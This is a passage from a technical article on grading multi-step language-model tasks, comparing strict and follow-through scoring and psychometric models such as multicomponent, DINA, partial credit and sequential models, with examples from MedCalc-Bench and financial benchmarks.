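The strict key is the same for every run, but the grader computes the follow-through key separately for each run by applying a function, f, to the model's own earlier results. For the second-year margin, f divides profit by revenue, so the strict key is 52/520 = 10.0% and the follow-through key in the faulty run is 52/420 = 12.4%. For the conclusion, f returns "breach" if either margin is below 11% and "no breach" otherwise. The correct margins of 12.5% and 10.0% give a strict key of "breach", and the model's margins of 12.5% and 12.4% give a follow-through key of "no breach".

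The examiners' exceptions become extra conditions on the follow-through mark:

| Situation | Example for the second-year margin | Follow-through mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input, equally hard step | 52/420 = 12.4% | 1 |
| Result doesn't follow from the stated input | States revenue of 420, reports 10.0% | 0 |
| Input not stated | Reports 12.4% and no revenue | missing |
| Error removes the work | Copies the first-year figures again, so the margin is again 12.5% | missing |
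| Impossible result | 52/0.52 = 10,000% | 1, with 0 on a separate item for checking |

The third row follows the International Baccalaureate rule that a follow-through answer without working earns nothing. Several different mistakes can produce the same margin, so a grader who works backwards from 12.4% to a revenue of about 419 million can't be sure which mistake the model made. The task should therefore require the model to state every figure it uses.

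An examiner would give 0 to a step whose input isn't stated or that has become trivial, because an exam has to end in a total. An analyst who wants to estimate ability would do better to leave the mark out. For example, if the model copied the first-year figures twice, it never had to do a second division. A 0 would count the copying error again as a failure to divide, and a 1 would give credit for a division the model had already done. Leaving marks out also causes problems, since missing marks are most common in runs that started badly.

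In the last row of the table, the model misreads a revenue of 0.52 billion as 0.52 million. The division is correct, but an operating margin of 10,000% should have led the model to recheck the filing. Dividing and checking the result are different skills, so they need separate items. Separate items also allow credit for detecting mistakes, which the follow-through score does not.

Deciding whether a step has become easier takes judgement. A true margin of 10.0% is close to the 11% limit, while a misread revenue might give 60%, which is clearly not a breach. If a tester knows how the features of a step affect its difficulty, as in the linear logistic test model, they could let the changed step keep its mark and assign it a lower difficulty.

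A function like this exists for arithmetic and for clear rules such as the loan condition. No formula can calculate whether a firm's advantage over its competitors will last. An LLM judge has to decide whether such conclusions follow from the report's own evidence, and *RubricAtlas* found that two judges barely agreed on general rules about reasoning.

### Rescoring MedCalc-Bench step by step

MedCalc-Bench is a set of problems in which a model reads a note about a patient and calculates a number that doctors use, such as body mass index. Its original scoring rule accepted any final answer within 5% of the correct one. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) rescored the answers by dividing each into four steps: choosing the formula, extracting the patient's values, calculating, and giving the final answer.

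They first had to repair the answer key. After a review by two clinicians, they removed 108 of the 1,048 cases, leaving 940. For one calculator, a mistyped formula had made every answer in the key wrong. In 45 cases with negative answers, the key had the upper and lower limits swapped, so no answer could pass. A strict score depends on an accurate key, and a key that covers every step has more places for such mistakes than one that covers only final answers.

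An LLM judge then marked each step as right or wrong, and a case counted as correct only if all four steps passed. Under this rule, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. To check the judge, two medical experts marked 46 answers by hand:

| Step | What the judge compared it with | Kind of score | Judge and experts agreed | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
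| Formula | Reference formula | strict | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| Extraction | Correct patient values | strict | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Calculation | The model's own formula and values | follow-through | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Final answer | Correct answer | strict | 97.8% | 95.7% |

With 46 answers, changing one mark moves the agreement between two graders by about two percentage points, so most of these differences are small. The judge was weakest on extraction, which is a problem for financial reports, where misreadings are common. These percentages also don't correct for agreement by chance.

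The fall of 19 points does not measure hidden step errors alone, because the tolerance changed at the same time. An answer with two decimal places now had to be within 0.005 of the correct one. One of the cases that Wang, Xia and colleagues describe shows why this matters. A patient had a sodium level of 127 and a glucose level of 527, and the question asked for the sodium level corrected for glucose:

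Correct: 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.248

Model: 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432

The model used the wrong coefficient and forgot to subtract 100, but its answer was well within 5% of the correct one, so it passed under the original rule. The judge failed the formula and passed the extraction and the arithmetic. The final answer also failed because it was off by 1.8. A stricter check of the final answer alone would therefore have caught this error, but the step marks also show that it was in the formula.

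The published figures don't show how much of the fall comes from each change. It is also unclear how strictly the judge applied the new tolerance, because under the instructions in the paper's appendix it had to accept final answers rounded to the nearest integer, which contradicts the limit of 0.005.

The sodium case also shows an inconsistency in the method. By the paper's formal definition, a step can be correct only if the step before it is correct. The arithmetic followed a wrong formula, so it should have failed, but the judge passed it because 127 + 0.016 × 527 does equal 135.432. This doesn't affect overall accuracy, since one failed step is enough to fail the case. But the pass rate for calculation alone would be much lower under the definition than under the judge's marking.

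### Conditional correctness and first errors

Wang, Xia and colleagues also define two rates that show where a chain breaks. A step's conditional correctness is how often it is right when every earlier step is right. Its first-error rate is the share of failed cases in which it is the first step to go wrong. If V₁, V₂ and so on mean that step 1, step 2 and so on are right, then for step i:

CCᵢ = P(Vᵢ | V₁, …, Vᵢ₋₁)

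FEᵢ = P(V₁, …, Vᵢ₋₁, not Vᵢ | at least one step is wrong)

Suppose a model does the margin task on 1,000 filings, with the steps grouped into three:

| Step | Runs with no error so far | Still right after this step | Conditional correctness | First errors | First-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 200 | 63% |
| Calculation | 800 | 760 | 95% | 40 | 13% |
| Conclusion | 760 | 684 | 90% | 76 | 24% |

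The share of runs with no errors is the product of the steps' conditional correctness, 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684. By the chain rule of probability, this holds whether or not the scores are locally independent. End-to-end accuracy can be higher than 68.4% because it also includes runs that reach the right answer despite an error, such as the one that read 520 as 620 and still correctly reported a breach.

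First-error rates are easy to misread because they are shares of all failed runs, and that total changes. If the bank replaced its scans with a database and extraction became perfect, 950 runs would still be correct after the calculation and 855 after the conclusion. Of the 145 failed runs, 95 would have their first error at the conclusion, so that step's first-error rate would rise from 24% to 66%, although the model would draw conclusions as well as before. The step's conditional correctness would stay at 90%.

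A tester who measures only conditional correctness doesn't have to choose between strict and follow-through scoring. When every earlier step is right, the model's own inputs are the correct inputs, so both methods give the same mark.

Conditional correctness takes less work to measure than the correct-input score, but the two can differ even though both describe a step with the right inputs. Conditional correctness is calculated only from the runs that reached the step with the right inputs, and these tend to have the easier filings. Suppose half the filings are simple, and the model extracts the right figures from 90% of them and always calculates the margin correctly. The other half are complicated because the model has to adjust for a business that the firm sold. It extracts the right figures from only 50% of these, and when it has the right figures, it calculates the margin correctly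 only 70% of the time. Of 1,000 runs, 700 reach the calculation with the right figures (450 simple, 250 complicated), and 625 of those get it right, so conditional correctness is 89%. The correct-input score, for which the tester supplies the right figures for every filing, would be 85%.

The rates were useful for testing repairs. Wang, Xia and colleagues built a system called MedRaC, which looks up the formula in a library and has the model write code to do the arithmetic. The full system was 64.7% accurate. Without the lookup, accuracy fell to 25.6%, and the conditional correctness of the formula step fell from 92.7% to 46.5%. Without the code, accuracy fell to 53.1%.

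The published rates for the calculation step are less reliable. Combined with the full system's accuracy, they would mean fewer cases passed the first three steps than passed all four, which is impossible. They also depend heavily on the judge. Without the code, three LLM judges put the conditional correctness of calculation at 76.5%, 87.0% and 96.4%.

A separate count of errors gives clearer evidence. For this count, the judge checked each answer for every type of error separately, so one answer could have several. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model:

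| Version | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 757 | 426 | 301 |
| With formula lookup | 211 | 318 | 213 |
| With code | 776 | 91 | 416 |
| With both | 170 | 74 | 237 |

Each repair mainly reduced the errors it was meant to reduce. The lookup removed almost three quarters of the formula errors. The code removed almost four fifths of the arithmetic errors and did not change the number of formula errors. This is good evidence that engineers can use step marks to choose the right repair. However, the steps were not completely separate. The lookup also reduced arithmetic errors, and extraction errors increased when the code was used alone. With both repairs in place, extraction errors went from the least common of the three kinds to the most common.

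### When each answer gets only one error label

Some benchmarks record only the first error found in each answer. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on company filings in XBRL, a format where every figure has a machine-readable tag. One task uses 332 real cases of mistakes in filings, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. The model has to give both the reported value and the correct one.

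An LLM judge applies three checks and stops at the first failure. If the answer isn't in the required format, it gets S, for a structural error. If the format is right but the reported value is wrong, it gets E, for an extraction error. If only the value it should have reported is wrong, it gets C, for a calculation error. An answer that passes all three checks gets A, for accurate.

Suppose a filing reports a total of 255.5 million, but its parts add up to 142.4 million. Four answers in the right format could then receive these labels:

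| Reported value | Calculated value | Label | Extraction mark | Calculation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255.5 | 142.4 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 255.5 | 152.4 | C | 1 | 0 |
| 225.5 | 142.4 | E | 0 | 1 |
| 225.5 | 152.4 | E | 0 | 0 |

The last two answers both get an E, although only one contains a correct calculation, so an E doesn't show whether the model can calculate. This is not a carried error, because the model gets the correct total by adding up the parts, without using the reported total. Both numbers are in the answer, so they could have had separate marks without extra work.

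The labels can make a model look better at calculation than it is. Fin-o1-14B, a small model trained for finance, had the highest accuracy on this task, at 13.9%. Only 9% of its answers were labelled C, which the paper treats as a sign of reliable numerical reasoning. But 71% of its answers failed the format check, so their calculations were never checked. Only about 23% of its answers reached the last check (the 13.9% that passed and the 9% that failed), and roughly four in ten of those were wrong. The true share of answers with a wrong calculation could be anywhere from 9% to 86%, the upper limit being the share if every answer labelled S or E also contained one.

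Fin-o1-14B may still have been better at calculation than the others. For most of the other models, more than 80% of the answers that reached the last check failed it. But the comparison is uncertain, because Fin-o1-14B put few answers in the right format, and those may have been on the easier filings.

### Weak interpretation or missing inputs?

Strict scores for separate skills raise a related problem, because a low score for a late step can come from the earlier ones. Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *FinDeepResearch*, asked 16 AI systems to write reports on 64 listed companies from eight stock markets. Some of the systems were research agents, which search the web repeatedly before they write. Each report has 247 graded items, and every item belongs to one of four capabilities:

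| Capability | What it covers | Best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Finding facts in the sources | 59.5 |
| Calculation | Working out numbers | 44.6 |
| Abstraction | Summarizing patterns | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | Drawing out findings and implications | 20.3 |

Zhu, Ng and colleagues conclude that interpretation is the hardest of the four and the most promising area for improvement, but the scores alone can't establish this. An LLM judge compared every number with the correct one, so recognition and calculation were scored strictly. A margin calculated from a misread revenue figure counts as a failed calculation even if the arithmetic is right.

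Grok 4 DeepSearch had the best score for both recognition and calculation. If it finds a given figure 59.5% of the time, it will have both figures needed for a ratio about 35% of the time when its errors are independent, and at most 59.5% of the time when they always occur together. Its calculation score of 44.6 lies between these values. The items differ too much for an exact comparison, but an agent that never made an arithmetic mistake could have received this score.

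Interpretation could suffer in the same way, and the results for different parts of the report suggest that it did. The best score was 45.4 for business analysis, where agents explain a firm's profitability and competitive position, but only 17.0 for market performance, which requires share prices for a whole year, news, market indices and exchange rates. One report needed a firm's annualized volatility, which measures how much its share price fluctuates. The correct value was 17.4%. OpenAI's o3-deep-research gave 20.1%, and GPT-5 with web search answered "N/A", which is not an error of interpretation. Zhu, Ng and colleagues say such failures arise mainly because daily prices are hard to obtain.

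There is also evidence against this explanation. Research agents were clearly better than the other systems at recognition and calculation, but their lead was much smaller in interpretation. If missing inputs were the whole problem, better searching should have helped with interpretation too, though it might not have if none of the systems could get the prices.

The paper also doesn't specify which items count as interpretation, so the low scores for market performance and interpretation may overlap only partly. The four scores are on different scales. For abstraction, the judge gave partial credit according to how many claims from a reference answer the report covered. Interpretation items used a mix of right-or-wrong marks, claim coverage and a ten-point scale written by an LLM. An agent could lose marks under any of these methods for a reasonable interpretation that differed from the reference.

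The score of 20.3 is therefore good evidence that the finished reports lacked the expected interpretations, but weak evidence that the systems were bad at interpreting. Missing inputs probably explain a substantial part of the low score, though the published results don't show how much.

The reports date from autumn 2025, and stronger systems now exist, but newer results have not settled the question. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ten research agents on 104 questions from users of a financial research service. The agents met between 22% and 59% of 2,600 yes-or-no criteria. These criteria cover comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so they don't separate finding a figure from interpreting it. Luan and colleagues also dropped any criterion on which three LLM judges disagreed for any of the ten reports, which probably removed many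 of the harder questions of interpretation.

A correct-input score would help to separate the two explanations. A tester could give the agents the share prices, the news and the financial statements, and ask for the same interpretations again. If the best score stayed near 20, the problem would be in interpretation or in how the judge marks it. If it rose to about 45, the level of the business analysis, most of the problem was in finding the inputs.

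## From step abilities to success on the whole task

Each correct-input score measures only one step. To predict how often the whole report will be right, a tester also has to make an assumption about how the steps combine, mainly about whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

In a compensatory model it can. The abilities are added together before they enter the logistic curve. For an item that needs reading (θ₁) and calculating (θ₂):

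P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

Here d is the item's difficulty, and a₁ and a₂ are the weights of the two abilities. In a conjunctive model, also called noncompensatory, both skills have to succeed. Each has its own curve and its own difficulty, and the two chances are multiplied:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

The table applies both rules to three hypothetical language models. The weights are 1, d is 1.1, and b₁ and b₂ are 0, so that the two rules give the same result for the average model.

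| Language model | Reading | Calculating | Compensatory | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average at both | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Reads well, calculates badly | 3 | −3 | 25% | 5% |
| Good at both | 2 | 2 | 95% | 78% |

The rules' predictions differ most for the lopsided language model, which reads well but calculates correctly only 5% of the time. Under the compensatory rule, its strong reading makes up for its weak calculating, while under the conjunctive rule it almost always fails, however well it reads. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) likewise describes a compensatory item as easy if either skill is high and a conjunctive item as easy only if both are.

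Lutz (2014), in *Guessing and Cognitive Diagnostics*, gives a school example of a conjunctive item, which asks how many committees of three can be formed from five people. A student who is perfect at arithmetic but doesn't recognize it as a combinations question will not reach the correct answer, 10.

In *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, Embretson and Yang (2006) reject the compensatory rule for work done in stages, because a later stage needs correct information from the earlier ones and skill at the later stage cannot make up for an early failure. The margin task fits this argument, since skill at division cannot correct a revenue figure of 420 that should be 520.

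Compensation is more plausible inside a single step. A language model that is bad at reading blurred digits but good at accounting might correct its reading by using the fact that the divisions' revenues add up to 520. A tester could therefore reasonably use a compensatory rule within the extraction step and a conjunctive rule between extraction and calculation.

Choosing the wrong rule can distort the ability estimates. The lopsided language model in the table passes about 4.5% of such items if the conjunctive rule is true. An analyst who fits the compensatory formula to those results will estimate the sum of its two abilities as about −1.95, when the true sum is 0. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) cites two earlier studies that disagree about how much this matters in practice. DeMars (2016) simulated conjunctive data and found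 little difference in error between the two kinds of model, while Buchholz and Hartig (2018) found that compensatory models significantly underestimated skills. The results may depend on how many lopsided respondents a simulation contains.

There is some evidence from language models themselves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds, such as listing the actions that are possible in a given situation or working out whether a situation can ever be reached. They tested 11 open-weights language models under up to three conditions (answering directly, reasoning first, or working as an agent with scratch files) and fitted several statistical models to the results:

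| Statistical model | Error on held-out answers (log loss) | Held-out answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 0.353 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, conjunctive | 0.325 | 86.1% |

Lower log loss is better. The improvement from one ability to two conjunctive ones means the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from 0.70 to 0.72. This gain is small, but it was measured on answers that were not used to fit the models.

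The compensatory model that Huang and colleagues tested adds the two abilities without weights. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ is just one number, so this is the one-ability model written differently, and it could not have done much better. They found that it was hardly better and concluded that strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other, but the result doesn't support that conclusion. A real test of compensation would let some items depend more on one ability and other items more on the other.

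The paper also reports that the conjunctive model scores best on BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows. But the published values match the usual formula only for a sample size of nine. With a sample of ten or more, the one-ability model would have scored better. The held-out predictions are better evidence. They favor the conjunctive model with two abilities over the one-ability model, but they don't show that it beats a proper compensatory model.

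### Embretson's multicomponent latent trait model

The best-known conjunctive model for tasks done in stages is the multicomponent latent trait model, which Susan Embretson published in 1980 under the name Susan Whitely. A component is a stage of the work, such as extraction. Each component k has its own ability θₖ and its own difficulty bₖ in a given item, and a Rasch curve connects the two:

P(whole task right) = Πₖ exp(θₖ − bₖ) / (1 + exp(θₖ − bₖ))

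The sign Π means that the chances for all the components are multiplied. Each factor is a step's conditional correctness, meaning its chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. The product holds for any chain, but the model also assumes that each factor follows a Rasch curve with its own ability, and this assumption can be wrong.

Suppose a language model has these abilities for the three steps of the margin task:

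| Step | Ability | Difficulty | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Whole task if this step were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Calculation | 1.60 | −0.40 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Conclusion | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The chance that the whole task is right is 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.62 = 0.40, so the report is wrong more often than not, even though each step is right more than 60% of the time.

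If a calculator makes the language model's calculations perfect, its chance of success on the whole task rises only from 0.40 to 0.73 × 0.62 = 0.45. Without the calculator, 269 of 1,000 runs fail at extraction, 87 at calculation and 245 at the conclusion, and 399 succeed. With it, the 87 runs that failed at calculation reach the conclusion, but only 54 of them pass. Raising the chance of passing the conclusion from 0.62 to 0.70 instead would help about as much. In a compensatory model, by contrast, a large enough rise in calculating ability would push the chance of success on the whole task towards 1.

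Huang and colleagues' results may be an example of such a ceiling. Larger language models and longer reasoning improved one of their two abilities, checking what a single action does, but hardly improved the other, exploring the possible situations as a whole. Average accuracy was 2.9% on the kind of problem that depended most on this second ability. The models were all fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems might not have the same limit.

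The product applies to one respondent and one item at a time, and multiplying averages over many filings can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example with simple and complicated filings, extraction succeeded for 70% of filings, and calculation succeeded for 85% when the right figures were supplied. Multiplying these gives 59.5%, but both steps were right in 62.5% of runs, because the filings that were hard to extract from were also hard to calculate with. The multicomponent model avoids this error by giving each filing its own difficulty for each component.

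### Why the model needs data on the separate steps

A record of which reports were right and which were wrong is not enough to estimate three abilities, because the overall success rate determines only the product of the three steps' success rates. An overall rate of 0.40 could come from step rates of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.62 in any order, or from three rates of 0.74. More runs on the same filing would measure the overall rate more precisely but would not separate the step rates.

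Embretson's original solution was to test the components separately. In her 1980 study, people first solved ordinary verbal analogies and later did two subtasks made from the same items. In one, they saw the incomplete analogy without answer options and had to state the rule behind it. In the other, they received a correct rule and had to pick the option that fitted. The second subtask therefore gave a correct-input score, like asking for the margin with the correct revenue and profit supplied.

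A tester who has results for both the subtasks and the whole item can check how well the subtasks account for success on the whole. Embretson and Yang use two rates, where a is the chance of passing the whole item after passing all of its subtasks, and g is the chance of passing it after failing at least one. If the subtasks cover everything the item requires and a pass reflects a lasting skill, a should be close to 1 and g close to 0.

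Neither holds when the result of each attempt is drawn separately. Embretson and Yang simulated 2,000 test-takers and 15 items with two components, and drew the result for the whole item separately from the results for its subtasks. The components were correct by construction, yet a was 0.64 and g was 0.29. Language models could easily produce the same pattern, since a model that reads a figure correctly in 73% of runs may read it correctly in the subtask and wrongly in the full report. A low a could therefore mean that the tester has overlooked a step, or only that runs vary. Repeating both the subtasks and the full task many times, and comparing success rates instead of single results, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

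Subtasks require a lot of testing, because every item has to be given several times in different forms. In 1995 the psychometrician Eric Maris published models that don't need subtasks. They treat the result of each component as a latent response, a pass or fail that nobody observes. His estimation method starts with provisional abilities and difficulties and calculates how likely each pattern of hidden passes and failures is. It then uses those likelihoods to improve the abilities and difficulties, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the example above, the method would give a run that ended in a wrong report a probability of 0.27/0.60 = 0.45 of having failed at extraction.

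This only works if some other constraint separates the components. In 1995, Embretson used such constraints to separate working memory from general control of one's thinking in a test of abstract reasoning. Earlier studies had shown that the number and level of the rules in a problem predicted how much it strained working memory, and she assumed that every problem placed the same demands on control. With those constraints, she could estimate both abilities from the final answers alone. If the assumption about control was wrong, the estimates would be wrong too, and the final answers might not reveal the error.

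A newer procedure by Yang and Embretson needs fewer constraints but is somewhat less accurate. In the simulation, the estimated abilities correlated with the true ones at about 0.82 when only the final results were available, at 0.91 with only the subtasks, and at 0.93 with both. Embretson and Yang say the procedure needs further development.

The 2013 version of the model takes a different approach. Embretson and Yang (2013), in *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, allow different items to involve different components, as in a school mathematics test where some questions need only calculation and others need reading as well. For each component m:

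P = Πₘ [1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bₘ)))]^cₘ, where bₘ = Σₖ qₘₖ ηₘₖ

The exponent cₘ is 1 if the item involves the component. Otherwise it is 0, which makes the component's factor 1, so it doesn't affect the product. The second part calculates each component's difficulty from features of the item, as in the linear logistic test model.

Items with only one component can now replace subtasks. "Copy the second-year revenue" requires only extraction, "calculate the margin from these two figures" requires only calculation, and "does the firm breach its loan condition?", asked about a raw filing, requires all three components. A tester doesn't need every version of every item, as long as the test contains enough items of different kinds.

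The features can also show how better filings would affect success on the whole task. Suppose the extraction difficulty of 0.20 in the example is the sum of −0.40 for any filing and 0.60 for a blurred scan. On a clean filing, the chance of correct extraction would be 0.83 instead of 0.73, and the chance of success on the whole task would rise from 0.40 to 0.45, the same gain as from perfect arithmetic.

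*Delving into the Complexity of Analogical Reasoning* (Ramírez, Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the 2013 version for leaving out guessing and for assuming that all items within a component discriminate equally well. Its extended version accounts for guessing and lets discrimination vary between those items. The paper tests this version on 422 students' answers to 27 puzzles with figures. One component covered changes to the whole figure, such as rotation, and the other covered changes to details, such as a moving dot. The extended version fitted the data better than the 2013 version and predicted answers more accurately.

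The guessing parameter matters for conclusions with few possible answers. If a language model that makes an error at some step still gives the right verdict half the time, its chance of a correct verdict is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70, although only 40% of its runs have every step right. In the margin task, "guessing" mostly means making errors that happen to leave the verdict correct, such as reading 520 as 620, and their frequency depends on the filing. A firm with a true margin of 2% will still seem to be in breach after almost any misreading of its revenue, so a single guessing rate for all filings would be too crude.

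### Skills that are present or absent

Unlike the models so far, which all treat a skill as a matter of degree, the DINA model treats it as something a respondent either has or lacks. DINA stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". In electronics, an "and" gate gives a signal only if all of its inputs do. Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models With Few Assumptions*, set out the model in the form researchers now commonly use.

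The model starts from a skill table. If a respondent has every skill that an item requires, then ξ (xi) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The chance of passing is:

P = 1 − s if ξ = 1

P = g if ξ = 0

The slip rate s is the chance of failing despite having all the required skills, and the guess rate g is the chance of passing without at least one of them. (This g is specific to an item and differs from the g that links subtasks to a whole task.) For example, suppose s is 0.05 and g is 0.02 for the second-year margin, which requires finding, reading and calculating. A language model with all three skills passes 95% of the time. One that lacks only calculating passes 2% of the time, and so does one that has none of the three skills.

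Junker and Sijtsma describe a related model, NIDA, that attaches slips and guesses to skills instead of items. If each of the three skills has a 5% chance of a slip, the chance of a correct margin is 0.95³ = 0.86. NIDA suits a report better than DINA because every additional piece of work adds another chance of error.

Junker and Sijtsma warn that the terms "slip" and "guess" can mislead. A high rate of either may come from bad wording, a mistake in the skill table, or respondents who solved the item in another way. The last problem occurred in their own data, where children had to reason from other pairs to compare two objects they had not seen side by side. On two tasks with wooden disks, none of the 417 children received credit, apparently because the size differences were large enough to judge by eye. The scoring rule required correct reasoning as well as correct answers. If it had required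 only correct answers, the DINA model would have classified those children as lucky guessers or as masters of a skill they had not used. A language model creates the same problem for a test of extraction when it recalls a firm's margin from memory instead of extracting it.

A yes-or-no account suits some report-writing skills well. A language model may know that operating margin means profit divided by revenue, or it may consistently divide by costs. It may or may not have a calculator, and it may or may not have been told that one-off gains don't count under the loan agreement. In these cases, its pass rates on comparable items over many runs should fall into two groups, one near 1 − s and one near g.

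Reading blurred digits, by contrast, has no natural line between having the skill and lacking it. One language model might get 99% of the digits right, another 92% and another 70%. DINA would have to put the first two in the same class and explain their errors with the same slip rate, but over 1,000 digits they would make 10 and 80 errors, a difference the bank would care about. The multicomponent model is therefore the better choice for extraction. A tester can find out which skills need it by looking at the spread of pass rates before fitting any model.

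The DINA model may be too strict even for school mathematics, where a pupil plausibly either knows a rule or doesn't. *Comparison among cognitive diagnostic models for the TIMSS 2007*, a study of an international test for ten-year-olds, reaches this conclusion and adds that models which give some credit for each skill might fit better. It also notes that the fit depends on the skill table, so a poor fit doesn't by itself prove that the skills are matters of degree.

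### Scores for partial progress

A report that gets the figures and margins right but the conclusion wrong is closer to success than one that fails at extraction. A score from 0 to 3 for the whole task, equal to the number of steps completed before the first error, can record this difference. Geoff Masters's partial credit model (1982) is a Rasch model for such scores.

Writers usually explain the model in terms of steps. Lutz illustrates it with 2 × (4 − 5)², which takes a subtraction, a square and a multiplication. A student earns one point for reaching −1, two for reaching 1 and three for the final answer, 2. The model has one parameter for each point, and a reader could easily take these for the difficulties of the subtraction, the square and the multiplication.

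Verhelst and Verstralen (2008), in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, show that this reading is wrong, as the Dutch statistician Ivo Molenaar had already argued in 1983. The reason lies in what the parameters compare. The parameter bⱼ governs the chance of a score of j among respondents whose score is either j or j − 1:

P(score is j, given that it is j or j − 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − bⱼ)))

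This leaves out everyone who got further than step j, although they all passed it.

Verhelst and Verstralen's example starts with the problem (1/2 + 0.25)/0.03, which requires an addition and then a division and comes to 25. They add a further step in several versions. One version asks for the square root of the result, which a fair number of 15-year-olds could find. Another puts the result inside an integral that almost none of them could solve. The addition and the division are the same in both. For students of one particular ability, the scores might be distributed like this:

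| Score | Meaning | Version with square root | Version with integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Addition wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Addition right, division wrong | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Both right, last step wrong | 0.15 | 0.44999 |
| 3 | All right | 0.30 | 0.00001 |

In both versions, 90% of the students get the addition right, and half of those students get the division right. If the division parameter measured how difficult the division is, it would be the same in both versions.

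Among students with a score of 1 or 2, 25% (0.15/0.60) have a 2 in the square-root version and almost exactly 50% do in the integral version. If we place these students at θ = 0, the parameter for the division is 1.10 in the square-root version and 0 in the integral version. The division seems easier in the integral version only because the step after it is harder, which leaves students who would have gone on to find the square root stuck at a score of 2.

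A model that does measure the difficulty of steps has to ask a different question: of the respondents who reached a step, how many passed it? This is the sequential model, which Gerhard Tutz and a Dutch group around De Vries, Verhelst and Glas developed independently around 1990:

P(step j right, given that all earlier steps are right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − bⱼ)))

For the same students, the two models give these parameters:

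| Step | Partial credit, square root | Partial credit, integral | Sequential, square root | Sequential, integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −1.50 | −1.50 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Division | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Last step | −0.69 | 10.71 | −0.69 | 10.71 |

In the sequential model, only the parameter for the last step changes, as it should. The two models match at the last step because no step follows it.

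The mistake could lead a bank to misjudge a repair to a language model. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, 40 had their first error at calculation and 76 at the conclusion. Of the 116 runs that scored 1 or 2, 76 scored 2, so the partial credit model would put the chance behind its calculation parameter at 66%, although the language model calculated correctly in 95% of the runs that got that far. If an engineer improved the conclusion from 90% to 99%, only about 8 runs would still score 2, and the partial credit figure for calculation would drop from 66% to 17%. The sequential model would still give 95%, but someone who took the partial credit figure for the difficulty of calculating would think that the repair had made the language model much worse at arithmetic.

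In both the sequential model and the multicomponent model, the chance of a full score is the product of the chances of passing each step, but the sequential model in this form has a single ability for all the steps. It also uses the point at which each run stopped, which is lost if reports are only recorded as right or wrong. A tester who has those stopping points can add separate abilities for extraction, calculation and conclusion to the same structure.

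The partial credit model is still useful for total scores. Verhelst and Verstralen prove that it correctly describes the total score on a group of right-or-wrong items even if the items are linked, without anyone having to work out how. For seven linked items it needs only seven parameters, compared with 127 for a full description, but it gives no information about the separate steps.

The proof also requires the links between the items to be equally strong at every level of ability. A chain breaks this condition because a run that gets the figures right scores exactly 1 only if it then fails at the calculation, which becomes rarer as ability rises. The partial credit model is therefore an approximation for strict scores on a report, even for the total.

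### A step reached with wrong inputs

In the faulty run, the second-year division was correct but used a misread revenue. The statistical models treat that division in different ways, and none of them counts it as a success:

| Statistical model | Treatment of the division |
|---|---|
| Compensatory, with strict scores | A failed item, which lowers the estimates of reading and calculating |
| Multicomponent | No result for calculation, because its chance of success is defined only for correct inputs |
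| DINA, with strict scores | A failed item, explained by a missing skill or a slip |
| Partial credit | No point, because the run already failed at extraction |
| Sequential | Not observed, as if the run had ended at extraction |

Counting the division as failed does more harm. If a language model misreads many scans, a compensatory or DINA analysis may make it look bad at division too. Good items that test each skill separately reduce this risk, because they show that it divides correctly when it has the right figures.

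Leaving the division out is safer but wastes data. In the example, 200 of the 1,000 runs failed at extraction, and the sequential model doesn't use any calculation or conclusion that followed in those runs. If a language model often misreads figures, most of its later work could go unused. The sequential model was designed for the kind of test Verhelst and Verstralen describe, in which the next step appears only if the previous answer was right. Such a test has no later work to score after a wrong answer, but a language model keeps writing its report after misreading a figure.

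None of these models produces a follow-through score by itself. A grader has to create one before the analysis and enter it as an item that depends on calculating but not on reading. The faulty run would then count as a success at division. This treats the calculation of 52/420 as evidence about the ability to calculate 52/520. Such an inference is reasonable for a division but less so for a conclusion, because a wrong margin can make a close case look obvious.

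## Local independence and the two ways it fails

A run of the margin task gives seven scores. The sequential model does not use the scores after the first error. An analyst who wants to use all seven has to know how they depend on each other.

### The pairwise and full forms

Noventa, Spoto and colleagues (2026), in *On the Modeling of Local Dependence*, distinguish two forms of local independence. Let Xᵢ be the score on item i, either 1 or 0. The full or strong form requires that, for every ability θ and every pattern of scores x₁, …, xₙ:

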